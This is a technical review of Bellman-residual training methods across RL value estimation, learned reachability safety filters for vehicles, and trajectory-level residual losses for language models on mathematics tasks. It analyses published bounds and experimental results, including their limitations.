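The factor $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often the samples include it. It is 1 if the samples match the optimal policy's visits, and infinite if they miss a state that the optimal policy visits.

The reason is clearest when all the samples come from the starting state. To reach a reward two moves away, the agent may have to change both its first and second actions. Changing only the first gains nothing, so the residual at the start is zero and the search stops. Samples from the intermediate state would have shown the possible gain.

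Geist and colleagues compared residual minimisation with direct maximisation of the average return on 100 randomly generated problems, each with 30 states and four actions, using exact gradients for both methods. They varied $C$ from 1 to 25 by mixing the ideal samples with samples from the starting state alone. Residual minimisation matched the direct method only at $C=1$. As $C$ grew, its results worsened until it barely improved on the initial policy, while the direct method was unaffected. In a separate test with uniform sampling, the direct method often improved the policy while the residual rose.

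These were small problems with exact calculations, so we can infer little from them about how hard either method is to run on a real task. But exact calculation rules out noise and poor value estimates as causes of the failure. The designer would need to know before training roughly which states the optimal policy visits.

### When a small Bellman error is enough

If the Bellman error is small at every state and action, the values are accurate. The standard bound is

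$$\text{largest value error}\;\le\;\frac{\text{largest Bellman error}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma=0.99$ and the largest Bellman error is 0.01, the learned values are within 1 of the true values. Lee and Yang prove a related bound for optimal values and extend it to the policy that follows the learned values. That policy's loss is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the square root of the sum of squared Bellman errors, a factor of 198 at $\gamma=0.99$.

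When every state and action has its own entry in a table, the loss has only one stationary point, the correct solution, but gradient descent can take a very long time to reach it. In a loop of two states with $\gamma=0.99$, errors with opposite signs in the two states grow if the step size is above about 0.5. At a step size of 0.5, cutting an error that is equal in both states by 99% takes about 92,000 steps. Value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each value with its Bellman target, takes 459 steps to achieve the same reduction.

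With function approximation, the loss may have several stationary points. In *Analysis and Optimisation of Bellman Residual Errors with Neural Function Approximation*, Gottwald, Gronauer and colleagues (2022) argue that networks with enough parameters can avoid poor local minima under certain conditions, including that an exact solution exists. To speed up convergence, they use a Gauss-Newton method, which uses approximate curvature as well as the gradient. They analyse the values of fixed policies in deterministic problems, where the double-sampling problem doesn't arise.

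The average Bellman error on the data limits the error in a policy's predicted return if the data cover the policy's visits. Jiang and Xie show that the error in the predicted return is at most $\sqrt{C}/(1-\gamma)$ times the root-mean-square Bellman error on the data, where $C$ now measures the mismatch between the data and the visits of the policy being evaluated. With $\gamma=0.99$, $C=4$ and a Bellman error of 0.1, the prediction could be off by as much as 20. In the three-state example, $C$ is infinite for any policy that goes left, because the data contain nothing from B.

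Their analysis also requires *Bellman completeness* to estimate the Bellman error from random transitions. This means that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function the network can represent gives another function the network can represent. A larger network is not necessarily closer to completeness, because it must also represent the targets of the functions it adds.

### Choosing between value functions without true values

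Designers often have to choose among several trained value functions using recorded data. Choosing the one with the lowest squared temporal-difference error can select the wrong function, as it would in the coin example, because that error includes the variance term.

Averaging the errors before taking their magnitude removes this bias. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) multiply each candidate value function's temporal-difference errors by the values of the other candidates and average the products. For the correct value function, all these averages should be close to zero. Their selector, LSTD-Tournament, chooses the candidate whose largest average, in absolute value, is smallest.

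van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply by the differences between candidates instead. If one candidate is correct, its difference from another is exactly that other candidate's value error. In the coin example, the two functions differ by 0 at S and by 2.5 at H and T. The products for the wrong function average 6.25 in size per episode, while those for the true function are zero, so the method picks the true one. It also subtracts a penalty that keeps poor candidates from distorting the comparison when none is exactly right.

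van der Laan and colleagues compared selectors on 3,200 held-out transitions per test. The Hopper candidates came from Liu and colleagues, who had computed the policy's values in simulators with altered gravity or noise. The candidates for DeepOPE, a set of four robot tasks, were trained networks. The table gives the mean error in the predicted return, in reward units for Hopper and as a fraction of the range of policy values for DeepOPE:

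| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairwise differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| Squared temporal-difference error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The squared error was the worst selector in every column. Even the best selector on DeepOPE was off by 59% of the range between policies, which is too inaccurate for most deployment decisions. Some of that error may come from the candidates rather than the selector. None of these selectors can solve the three-state example either, because every candidate there has zero error on every recorded transition, so multiplying the errors by anything can't distinguish the candidates.

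### Comparison with observed returns

The most direct check is to run the policy from a sample of states and compare the total discounted reward $G$ with the prediction. For a policy with true value $V^\pi(s)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(s)-G)^2\big]=\big(V(s)-V^\pi(s)\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(G).$$

The variance of simulated returns doesn't depend on the network, so with enough runs the more accurate network gets the better score. Fujimoto et al. and Liu et al. both used simulated returns as reference values, and Liu et al. averaged 128 runs for each value.

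A few runs can reveal a large error. If returns have a standard deviation of 50, the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 10, so an overestimate of 100 is easy to detect. The runs do have to be long enough to capture most of the return. At $\gamma=0.99$ and with steady rewards, the first 100 steps account for 63% of the return, and reaching 99% takes about 460 steps.

Returns and Bellman errors are closely related. Along any complete run, the temporal-difference errors satisfy

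$$\sum_t\gamma^t\delta_t=G-V(s_0).$$

For the network that outputs 200 everywhere, each $\delta_t$ is $-1$ and the discounted sum is $-100$, which is the full value error. The residuals contain this information, but squaring them discards their signs, and averaging them discards how they accumulate over time.

The designer can test a network that is supposed to give optimal values by running the greedy policy for those values. If the values were correct, this policy would earn the predicted return on average, so a clear shortfall proves that they are wrong. A match is weaker evidence that they are correct, because the network may undervalue an action that the agent never tries. In the three-state example, a single run would show that going left earns nothing.

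Running a new policy to measure its value may be too dangerous or expensive, for instance in medicine. Returns recorded under another policy can still give an unbiased estimate if each run is weighted by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Jiang and Xie point out that the variance of this estimate can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability and the new one is deterministic, only about one recorded run in a million matches the new policy's choices for 20 steps.

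A designer restricted to such data should at least check for next states from which no transition was recorded. That check would find B immediately. It is less decisive for robots with continuous actions, because almost every action the policy would take is missing from the data. The designer then has to judge whether the recorded actions are close enough to the policy's.

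## Continuous-time controllers and learned safety boundaries

Robots and vehicles move continuously, so their value functions satisfy an HJB equation as well as a Bellman equation. Some researchers train agents on both equations by adding the HJB residual to a bootstrapped loss. Others train a network on a residual to find the states from which a vehicle can still avoid a crash. In both cases, the values are returns to be maximised.

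### An HJB term in policy optimisation

Mukherjee and Liu (2023), in *Bridging Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, added the HJB residual to PPO, which uses a value network to judge whether each action turned out better than expected. Their algorithm, HJBPPO, changes only the value network's loss:

$$\tfrac12\big(V(x_t)-r_t-\gamma V(x_{t+1})\big)^2+\lambda\Big(V(x_t)\ln\gamma+r_t+\nabla V(x_t)\cdot\frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{\Delta t}\Big)^2,$$

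averaged over an episode. The observed change of state replaces the unknown dynamics, and $\lambda$ gives the two terms similar weight.

Across ten simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, HJBPPO scored clearly higher than PPO on two, learned faster or more steadily on three, did slightly better on three and made no difference on two. The error bands show variation between consecutive episodes, not between random seeds, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

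The HJB residual failed to converge on six tasks under PPO and on two under HJBPPO. Mukherjee and Liu took convergence as a sign that the value function had become optimal, but the residual uses the policy's own action instead of the best one, so the value function of a poor policy would also make the residual zero.

The two terms as published also have different solutions, because $\gamma$ discounts per step in the first and per unit of time in the second. With steps of 0.05 time units, the HJB term's horizon is 20 times as long. Some of the gain may therefore come from the longer horizon or a smoother value function.

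### Correcting the value gradient

The residual at a visited state contains only $\nabla V\cdot\dot x$, the slope in the direction of travel. It says nothing about the sideways slope, which a controller needs in order to decide whether to turn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Value Iteration for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train the gradient directly. Their value network's loss has three terms:

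- the absolute HJB residual;
- an *anchor* term, which is the squared error relative to an ordinary bootstrapped target and helps to fix the level of the values;
- a *value gradient iteration* term, which is the squared difference between the network's gradient and a bootstrapped target for it.

The gradient target comes from differentiating the Bellman equation with respect to the state:

$$\hat g_t=\Delta t\,\nabla r(x_t,u_t)+e^{-\rho\Delta t}J_t^{\top}\nabla V(x_{t+\Delta t}).$$

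Here $\rho$ is the discount rate, and the matrix $J_t$ describes how a small change in the current state affects the next state. The target covers every direction, but computing it requires learned models of the dynamics and the reward.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight cooperative tasks with up to six agents and up to 113 state variables. In the MuJoCo tasks, the time between actions varied randomly from 0.01 to 0.09 seconds. Over five seeds, the method learned fastest and reached the highest final return on every task, ahead of HJBPPO and three other continuous-time methods. Discrete-time algorithms did much worse on tasks such as Ant and HalfCheetah.

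Removing the gradient term lowered the return on every task. A test with two damped springs, which has an exact solution, shows why. With the gradient term, the error in the value gradient stayed below 0.02 almost everywhere along a test trajectory. Without it, the error often exceeded 0.08, even with the residual and anchor terms still in place.

Giving either the residual or the anchor term a much larger weight than the others also led to lower returns than balanced weights did. This supports using the residual as one signal among several.

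The gradient updates have weaker support from theory than from experiments. According to the published proof, they converge if the time step is short enough. The proof relies on an upper bound of $e^{-\rho\Delta t}(1+L\Delta t)$ on the factor by which each update multiplies the error, where $L$ limits how strongly the dynamics depend on the state. For short steps, however, this bound is about $1+(L-\rho)\Delta t$, which is below 1 only if $\rho$ exceeds $L$. In the spring test, $L$ is about 1.28 and $\rho$ is 0.95, so the proof does not apply, although the damping should make the updates converge anyway.

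An accurate value function may still produce an unstable controller. In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Policy Iteration*, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in which training seems to have converged but the resulting controller is unstable. The residual loss does not enforce stability, so they add a loss term based on a stable linear controller near the target state and formally verify the finished controller.

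### Values whose sign marks safety

Let $\ell(x)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. The *reachability value* is the smallest margin on the way to the final time $T$, under the control that makes this smallest margin as large as possible:

$$V(x,t)=\sup_u\min_{s\in[t,T]}\ell(x(s)).$$

If $V>0$, some control keeps the system out of the failure set until $T$. If $V\le0$, no control does. Control engineers call the set of states with $V\le0$ the *backward reachable tube*. With an adversary or a disturbance, $V$ assumes that it acts in the worst possible way. Without one, the equation is

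$$\min\Big\{\partial_tV+\max_u\nabla V\cdot f(x,u),\;\ell(x)-V\Big\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=\ell(x).$$

The second term keeps $V$ from exceeding the current margin. Where $V$ is below the margin, the first term keeps it constant along the best path.

A *safety filter* uses this function to supervise another controller. The filter does not intervene while $V>0$. When $V$ reaches zero, it takes over and applies the control that raises $V$ fastest. It therefore needs the correct sign of $V$ to intervene at the right time and the correct gradient to choose the right control.

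Suppose a car that can brake at 5 m/s² is $d$ metres from a wall. At speed $v$ its value is $V=d-v^2/10$, so at 10 metres it can stop safely from any speed below 10 m/s. If the learned value is 0.5 metres too high, this limit appears to be 10.25 m/s. Half a metre from the wall, the same error raises the apparent limit from 2.2 to 3.2 m/s. For small errors, the boundary moves by the error divided by the slope of $V$, so it moves furthest where the slope is shallowest.

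### DeepReach

Grid methods for this equation become impractical beyond about five state variables. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) instead trains a network to minimize the absolute value of the residual plus the error at the final time. Without the final-time term, any constant value function below the smallest margin would have zero residual.

The network uses sine activations because the residual and the controller both need accurate slopes, and a ReLU network's slope is constant over each piece of its domain. Training begins with 10,000 iterations at the final time $T$ only. Over the next 100,000 iterations, the range of sampled times gradually extends backwards from $T$, so that correct values can spread from the final time, where they are known, to earlier times.

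The main test was a one-second game in which a pursuing vehicle tries to come within 0.25 metres of an evading one. The network's mean squared error against a grid solution was 0.0001, or a typical error of 0.01, and its unsafe set had a volume error of 0.43%. Networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations had mean squared errors about ten times higher.

In a nine-variable game with two evaders, DeepReach also found states from which the pursuer could force the evaders to collide with each other. Analysing the vehicles in pairs misses these states. No grid solution exists for comparison, but simulated chases from two starting positions agreed with the network.

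Later versions build the final condition into the network's output. Even so, according to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), learning accurate boundaries takes a lot of data when the system has many variables and complex dynamics.

### False solutions that overstate safety

If there is no adversary, an almost-everywhere solution with the correct final values can label unsafe states as safe but never the reverse. $V$ cannot rise along any path while it is below $\ell$, so its starting value is at least the smallest margin on that path, whatever the control. False costs in the pursuit game can only be too low for much the same reason. With an adversary, both kinds of error are possible.

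*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure in this direction. On a model of a drone moving vertically, DeepReach labelled nearly every state safe, but its controller failed from 81% of those states. Other learning rates did not help, and the failure rate averaged 85%. Lee and colleagues call the result a nonphysical solution. It may have been a folded solution, but the failure rate alone does not show this.

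Other methods that train on a residual did much better on the same drone. The one from *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) had a false-safe rate of 2.6%, and a version of DeepReach with additional value labels had a rate of 1.4%. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that these labels come from model predictive control, which repeatedly plans over a short horizon, and that the loss combines them with the residual. Even approximate values from simulation can apparently steer training away from a false solution.

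### Testing the boundary by simulation

Testing a learned boundary doesn't require the true values. If the learned controller keeps the system safe from some starting state, that state is certainly safe, because a successful control exists. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses this fact to correct the boundary. It defines $\delta$ as the highest learned value of any state from which the controller fails, so every state with a learned value above $\delta$ is safe.

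Finding $\delta$ exactly would require testing every state, so they estimate it:

1. Draw $N$ random states with learned values above the current estimate, and simulate the controller from each.
2. If any run fails, raise the estimate to the highest learned value among the failures and repeat.
3. Stop when all $N$ runs succeed.

If each round uses $N\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\big(\ln\frac1\beta+1\big)$ runs, then with probability at least $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the remaining set is unsafe. For $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$, that is 75,683 runs per round. If more than 0.1% of the states led to failure, the chance of 75,683 successes in a row would be below $10^{-32}$.

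The size of the correction also measures the quality of the network. For a car avoiding a circular obstacle of radius 0.25, a deliberately undertrained network needed a correction of 0.37. A fully trained one needed $-0.0016$, so it was slightly too cautious. For three cars avoiding each other, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. About five of a million new states drawn from the remaining set led to collisions.

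A single bad state can determine the correction everywhere. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) therefore allows some failures. If $k$ of $N$ runs fail, the guaranteed bound can be any $\epsilon$ for which a failure rate of $\epsilon$ would produce $k$ or fewer failures in $N$ runs with probability at most $\beta$.

In the three-car problem, lowering the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% safe enlarged the certified set from 56% to 81% of the state space.

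They also retrained the network by regression on the margins observed in simulation, without using a residual, and weighted overestimates 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates. For a rocket landing between no-go zones, no part of the original safe set could meet a 99.99% guarantee, but after retraining, 19% of the state space did.

These percentages are for randomly drawn states, but a safety filter repeatedly brings the vehicle to the boundary, where failures are probably concentrated. The simulations also include no worst-case disturbances and assume the vehicle model is correct.

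### Penalising one sign of the residual

An ordinary residual loss treats overestimates and underestimates of safety alike. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, penalise them differently. Write

$$r=-\partial_tV-\max_u\min_d\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d),$$

where $d$ is the disturbance. A positive $r$ means that the predicted margin shrinks even under the best control, so the earlier prediction was too optimistic. If $r\le\delta$ everywhere and $V\le\ell$, the learned value exceeds the true one by at most $\delta T$.

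ConDR trains $r$ towards $-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. Its output formula guarantees $V\le\ell$. Penalising only values of $r$ above $-\epsilon$ made the network label every state unsafe. A second term prevents this by requiring either $r=-\epsilon$ or $V=\ell$ at each point. The exact solution of the shifted problem is never above the true value function and at most $\epsilon T$ below it.

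The table gives collision rates when each network is used as a safety filter. The first two rows use a learned adversary and starting states known to be safe, while the last two use no adversary and starting states that may already be unsafe.

| System | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two aircraft, relative positions | 3 | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
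| Three cars | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR intervened hardly more often than DeepReach, except on the quadrotor, where it acted on 1.4% of steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach. The one-sided loss accounts for only part of the improvement. In a test on the three-variable system with a simpler pursuer, the output formula alone reduced collisions from 4.6% to 1.9%, and the full method reduced them to zero.

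In the six-variable problem, ConDR labelled only 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, yet 7.8% of the runs from safe states ended in a collision. Wrong slopes in the learned value function are a plausible cause, because a filter can detect danger in time and still apply a poor control.

The guarantee requires a bound on $r$ over the whole domain. Givens and colleagues estimate one from 200,000 random points, but their estimate covers only 99% of the domain. The narrow strip around a false kink could easily lie in the remaining 1%, so the estimate does not rule out a folded solution.

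### Bootstrapped safety values

Contract2Reach avoids the residual altogether. It works backwards through time with a separate set of network weights for each time slice, and trains each slice by regression on targets from

$$V(x,t)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\;(1-\beta)V(x,t+\Delta t)+\beta\max_uV\big(x+f(x,u)\Delta s,\,t\big)\Big\},$$

where $\Delta t$ and $\Delta s$ are small steps and $\beta=\Delta t/(\Delta t+\Delta s)$. Since $\beta<1$, repeatedly applying the right-hand side leads to a unique solution for each slice, without discounting. Like the monotone differences for the exit problem, the exact scheme converges to the viscosity solution as the steps shrink. To guard against overestimates, the training target is the lower of this estimate and one from a simulated run.

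On the drone, the false-safe rate fell to 0.06%. Results were more mixed on a system with 40 variables, where DeepReach with planning labels had a false-safe rate of 0.25%, compared with 3.0% for Contract2Reach. But Lee and colleagues also examined the boundary on 100 two-dimensional slices, and DeepReach with labels had the wrong number of boundary curves on 72 of them, compared with 27 for Contract2Reach. These errors barely affect the false-safe rate because the slices occupy a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space. A designer needs both measures because a vehicle under a safety filter spends much of its time near the boundary.

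Bootstrapping can also train systems that rely on sensors. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a discrete-time Bellman equation to train a safety filter for a racing car. The filter takes more than 16,000 inputs describing the view from the car. It worked on new tracks without further training and prevented collisions in real time on a physical model car.

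## Language models trained on a trajectory-level Bellman residual

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. This makes text generation a decision problem. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. A checker scores the finished answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Values here are returns to be maximised. False kinks cannot arise because they need continuous states, but missing data and cancelling errors can still cause failures.

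### Logits as action values

At each step the model computes a number for every possible next token, called a *logit*. Writing $Q(s,a)$ for the logit of token $a$ after text $s$, the model's probabilities satisfy

$$\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

The letters $Q$ and $V$ are apt because of how people usually train these models. The training objective rewards good answers but penalises departures from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

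$$\text{maximise}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[r(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is a whole answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has exactly the form above if the logits satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}+\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)+V(s').$$

This is a Bellman equation in which a softened maximum, $V$, replaces the usual maximum and rewards are measured in units of $\beta$. The reward is zero until the last token, and $V$ is zero after the answer ends.

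*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the logits of any language model are the optimal action values for some reward, though not necessarily the one its designer wanted. It also shows that the logits have a free parameter, since adding the same constant to every logit at one state leaves the probabilities unchanged but shifts $V$ there by that constant. Two models that assign the same probabilities to text can therefore imply different values.

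### From one token to a whole answer

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, turn this equation into a training loss, abbreviated TBRM. The residual at token $h$ is

$$\delta_h=V(s_h)-V(s_{h+1})+\log\frac{\pi(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h|s_h)}-\frac{r(s_h,a_h)}{\beta}.$$

Summing over the answer cancels every $V$ except the one at the prompt, $s_1$. TBRM squares this sum and averages it over the sampled answers:

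$$L=\text{average of}\;\Big(V(s_1)+\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}-\frac{r(\tau)}{\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The method needs only a score for the finished answer, not grades for individual steps, and it needs no separate value network. It also doesn't need double sampling, because the current text and the chosen token determine the next state. Summing the residuals over a trajectory doesn't remove the need for double sampling, so random replies from a user or a tool would make it necessary again.

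Suppose that answers have two tokens, each either A or B, and that the base model picks each with probability ½. Only AA earns a reward of 1. Let $\beta=0.62$, so that $1/\beta=\ln5=1.609$. If $V$ starts at zero everywhere, AA has a residual of $-1.609$ and the other answers have none. The optimal policy makes AA more likely and has $V(s_1)=0.693$:

| Answer | Base probability | Optimal probability | Log ratio | Reward$/\beta$ | Residual |
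|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.916 | 1.609 | 0 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |

If the residual is zero on all four answers, the probabilities must be optimal, but the value after the first token can still be wrong. The correct value after A is 1.099. Adding 10 to both logits there raises it to 11.099 and changes the two per-token residuals of AA to $-10$ and $10$, which still sum to zero. The model generates the same text as before, so the error matters only when someone uses the intermediate values, for instance to decide which half-finished answers to continue.

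The sum causes this blindness, because a zero residual at every token of every answer would fix the intermediate values too.

### Missing answers and misplaced credit

In the two-token example, the residual can also be zero on all the data while the value is wrong, if some answers are missing. Suppose the data contain only AA and AB. A model with $V(s_1)=1.609$ that writes AA with probability 0.25 and AB with probability 0.05 has zero residual on both. Multiplying $V(s_1)$ by $\beta$ gives an implied value of 1, which means certain success at no penalty, but the model succeeds only a quarter of the time, no more often than the base model. It puts 70% of its probability on answers that start with B.

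Sampling new answers from the model would quickly expose this error. It would help less with a correct answer that the model almost never writes, because that answer would rarely appear in the data.

With a single recorded answer, the loss does not determine which token should get the credit. The optimal policy gives AA a probability of $0.75\times0.833=0.625$, but token probabilities of 1 and 0.625 have the same product and so the same residual. The loss could also reach zero with the token probabilities unchanged, if $V(s_1)$ rose to 1.609. Comparing several answers to the same prompt narrows the possibilities, but real training samples only a few of the possible answers, so which tokens get the credit depends largely on how the network generalises.

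These are deductions from the loss, and Yuan and colleagues do not test them. The closest evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to one prompt and so also cancels $V(s_1)$. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level. Both errors stood out in the trained model's per-token log ratios. This example is encouraging, but it does not measure how often the model assigns credit to the right tokens.

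*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss with a residual for every position in the answer, summed from that position to the end, so it constrains the intermediate values too. In the two-token example, the shift of 10 after A would leave a residual of 10. Clavier and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if the data cover every answer the base model could write, a condition that no real dataset meets.

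They also explain why they do not use the per-token residual. When the only reward comes at the end, a one-step loss moves that reward back about one token per update, so it takes about 1,000 updates to affect the first token of a 1,000-token answer.

Clavier and colleagues also measure each $V$ relative to the base model's. Without this correction, the logits at the start of training do not satisfy the Bellman equation even when every reward is zero, because the base model's training did not constrain their overall level. Minimising the residual would then change the model even though there is no reward to learn from. TBRM as published does not include this correction.

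In a test on a five-by-five grid with a reward of 4 along the way and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ consistently collected both. DPO and another whole-answer method missed the intermediate reward, but they received less information about where the rewards were.

### The convergence theorem

Yuan and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best penalised reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

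$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{H\,C\Big(\beta^2\varepsilon+\frac{H^2d}{N}\Big)}.$$

Here $H$ is the length of an answer, $d$ the number of weights, $N$ the number of sampled answers, and $\varepsilon$ how far the training loss is above its minimum. The coefficient $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the states and tokens that other policies would visit. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the optimal action values, that the weights and logits are bounded, and that the logits change smoothly with the weights. It also assumes that the answers are sampled independently from one policy, which can differ from the policy being trained.

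Yuan and colleagues prove that when a model is trained on a Bellman residual summed over a whole answer, it is enough for the data to cover individual states and actions. Covering whole answers becomes exponentially harder as they grow longer. The result helps little with text, because the state contains all the earlier tokens, so covering the last state and action means covering the whole answer. If the mismatch at each token contributes a factor of 1.01, then 1,000 tokens give a factor of about 21,000.

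The bound is also far too loose to be informative about the trained models. With 1.5 billion weights, answers of 2,048 tokens and about 390,000 samples, it exceeds five million, although the reward is at most 1. It is better read as describing how the error shrinks with more data. It concerns the policy's reward and gives no guarantee about the values at intermediate states.

### Scores on mathematics problems

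Yuan and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, on about 17,400 mathematics problems with integer answers. Each run had 760 steps of 128 problems. The baselines were PPO and GRPO, which replaces PPO's value network by comparing each answer's score with those of other answers to the same problem. The table gives accuracy in percent on two of the six benchmarks and the average over all six:

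| Model | Method | Answers per problem | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B | Before training | – | 5.0 | 63.4 | 23.8 |
| 1.5B | PPO | 1 | 11.4 | 72.2 | 32.9 |
| 1.5B | TBRM | 1 | 13.2 | 72.2 | 33.8 |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 4 | 13.0 | 71.2 | 34.6 |
| 1.5B | TBRM | 4 | 14.3 | 72.2 | 35.3 |
| 7B | Before training | – | 10.6 | 67.4 | 25.8 |
| 7B | PPO | 1 | 25.4 | 76.4 | 41.9 |
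| 7B | TBRM | 1 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 42.9 |
| 7B | GRPO | 4 | 28.9 | 79.8 | 44.1 |
| 7B | TBRM | 4 | 30.5 | 79.8 | 45.4 |

TBRM scored about one point higher than its counterpart on average. That gap is small given that the results appear to come from single training runs, and the baselines scored higher on some benchmarks. TBRM had a clearer advantage in memory and speed. With one answer per problem, it used a third less memory than PPO on the 7B model and ran 1.3 times as fast.

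These scores are weak evidence about the implied values. When the answers come from the current model, the average gradient of the squared residual has two parts. The first moves $V(s_1)$ towards the observed returns. The second is the ordinary policy gradient for the penalised reward, with $V(s_1)$ as a baseline. An error in the baseline adds noise to the second part but does not change its average. A model could therefore get much better at mathematics while its implied values were badly wrong, although the two parts share weights, so one could disturb the other.

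The residual was probably not small in these experiments either. Yuan and colleagues used $\beta=0.002$, which turns a reward of 1 into 500. For the residual to be zero on both a correct and a wrong answer to the same problem, training would have to reduce the probability of the wrong answer relative to the correct one by a factor of $e^{500}$. If a model solves a problem half the time and its log ratios are small compared with 500, the mean squared residual cannot be much below 62,500. So the runs show that lowering this loss improves accuracy, but not what happens once the loss is low.

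Yuan and colleagues use an example with two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 0, to argue for training $V(s_1)$ and the probabilities together instead of freezing $V(s_1)$ during each round. The frozen version gets stuck at equal probabilities in their example, but they allow the learner only two candidate functions. If the learner could choose any probabilities, the frozen version with $\beta=0.1$ would raise the better action's probability to about 87% in its first round.

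### The Countdown experiments

A 2026 study of arithmetic reasoning used TBRM to train a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Plain TBRM was unstable, and its residual loss swung widely with no clear downward trend. The trained model still solved 55% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 51% for RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

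The study then applied the same idea to the residuals, subtracting from each answer's residual the mean residual of the other answers to that prompt. A second addition, *hindsight relabelling*, reused a failed answer by changing the target to the number that the answer had actually reached. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16:

| Method | Steps | One attempt | 16 attempts |
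|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 33 | 76 |
| RLOO | – | 51 | 74 |
| TBRM | – | 55 | 74 |
| TBRM, mean subtracted | 100 | 56 | 78 |
| TBRM, mean subtracted | 150 | 46 | 84 |
| With hindsight relabelling | 130 | 58 | 76 |
| With hindsight relabelling | 200 | 64 | 74 |

Subtracting the mean made the loss fall steadily, but another 50 training steps lowered the first-attempt score by ten points while raising the score over 16 attempts. With hindsight relabelling, training beyond 200 steps could sharply reduce the variety of answers. The results were also sensitive to $\beta$, for which the study recommends 0.01 to 0.02 in one place and 0.001 in another.

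A variant that normalised within each group, as GRPO does, had a very low residual loss but stopped improving early and earned less reward than the version with the mean subtracted. Normalising changes the scale of the loss, so this is not clear evidence that a low residual can occur with wrong values, but it does show that the loss did not indicate which variant worked best.

All answers to a prompt share the same starting value, $V(s_1)$, so the subtraction cancels it from the adjusted term. The study does not discuss this side effect. The adjusted term carried 80% to 99% of the weight in the loss, so only the remaining 1% to 20% could train $V(s_1)$.

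### Implied values and success rates

Both sets of experiments measured task performance, and neither compared the implied values with actual success rates. Such a comparison first has to settle which value the network should match. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out two candidates: the probability that a given model will finish a partial answer correctly, and the optimal value under the penalty. They can be far apart. If the base model solves a problem with probability $p$, the optimal value at the prompt, in units of reward, is

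$$\beta\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)\approx1+\beta\log p$$

when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.002$ this is 0.991 for a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time and 0.999 for one it solves half the time. Correct optimal values would therefore be close to 1 for almost every solvable problem, even if the trained model still failed most of them.

The implied value is easier to check against the trained model's own success rate. The check averages the summed residuals, with their signs, over many of the model's answers to one prompt. Multiplied by $\beta$, this average is the implied value minus the model's success rate after the penalty. With 100 answers, the standard error is at most about 0.05 if the penalty varies little. Training already computes these residuals, so the check needs only more samples per prompt.

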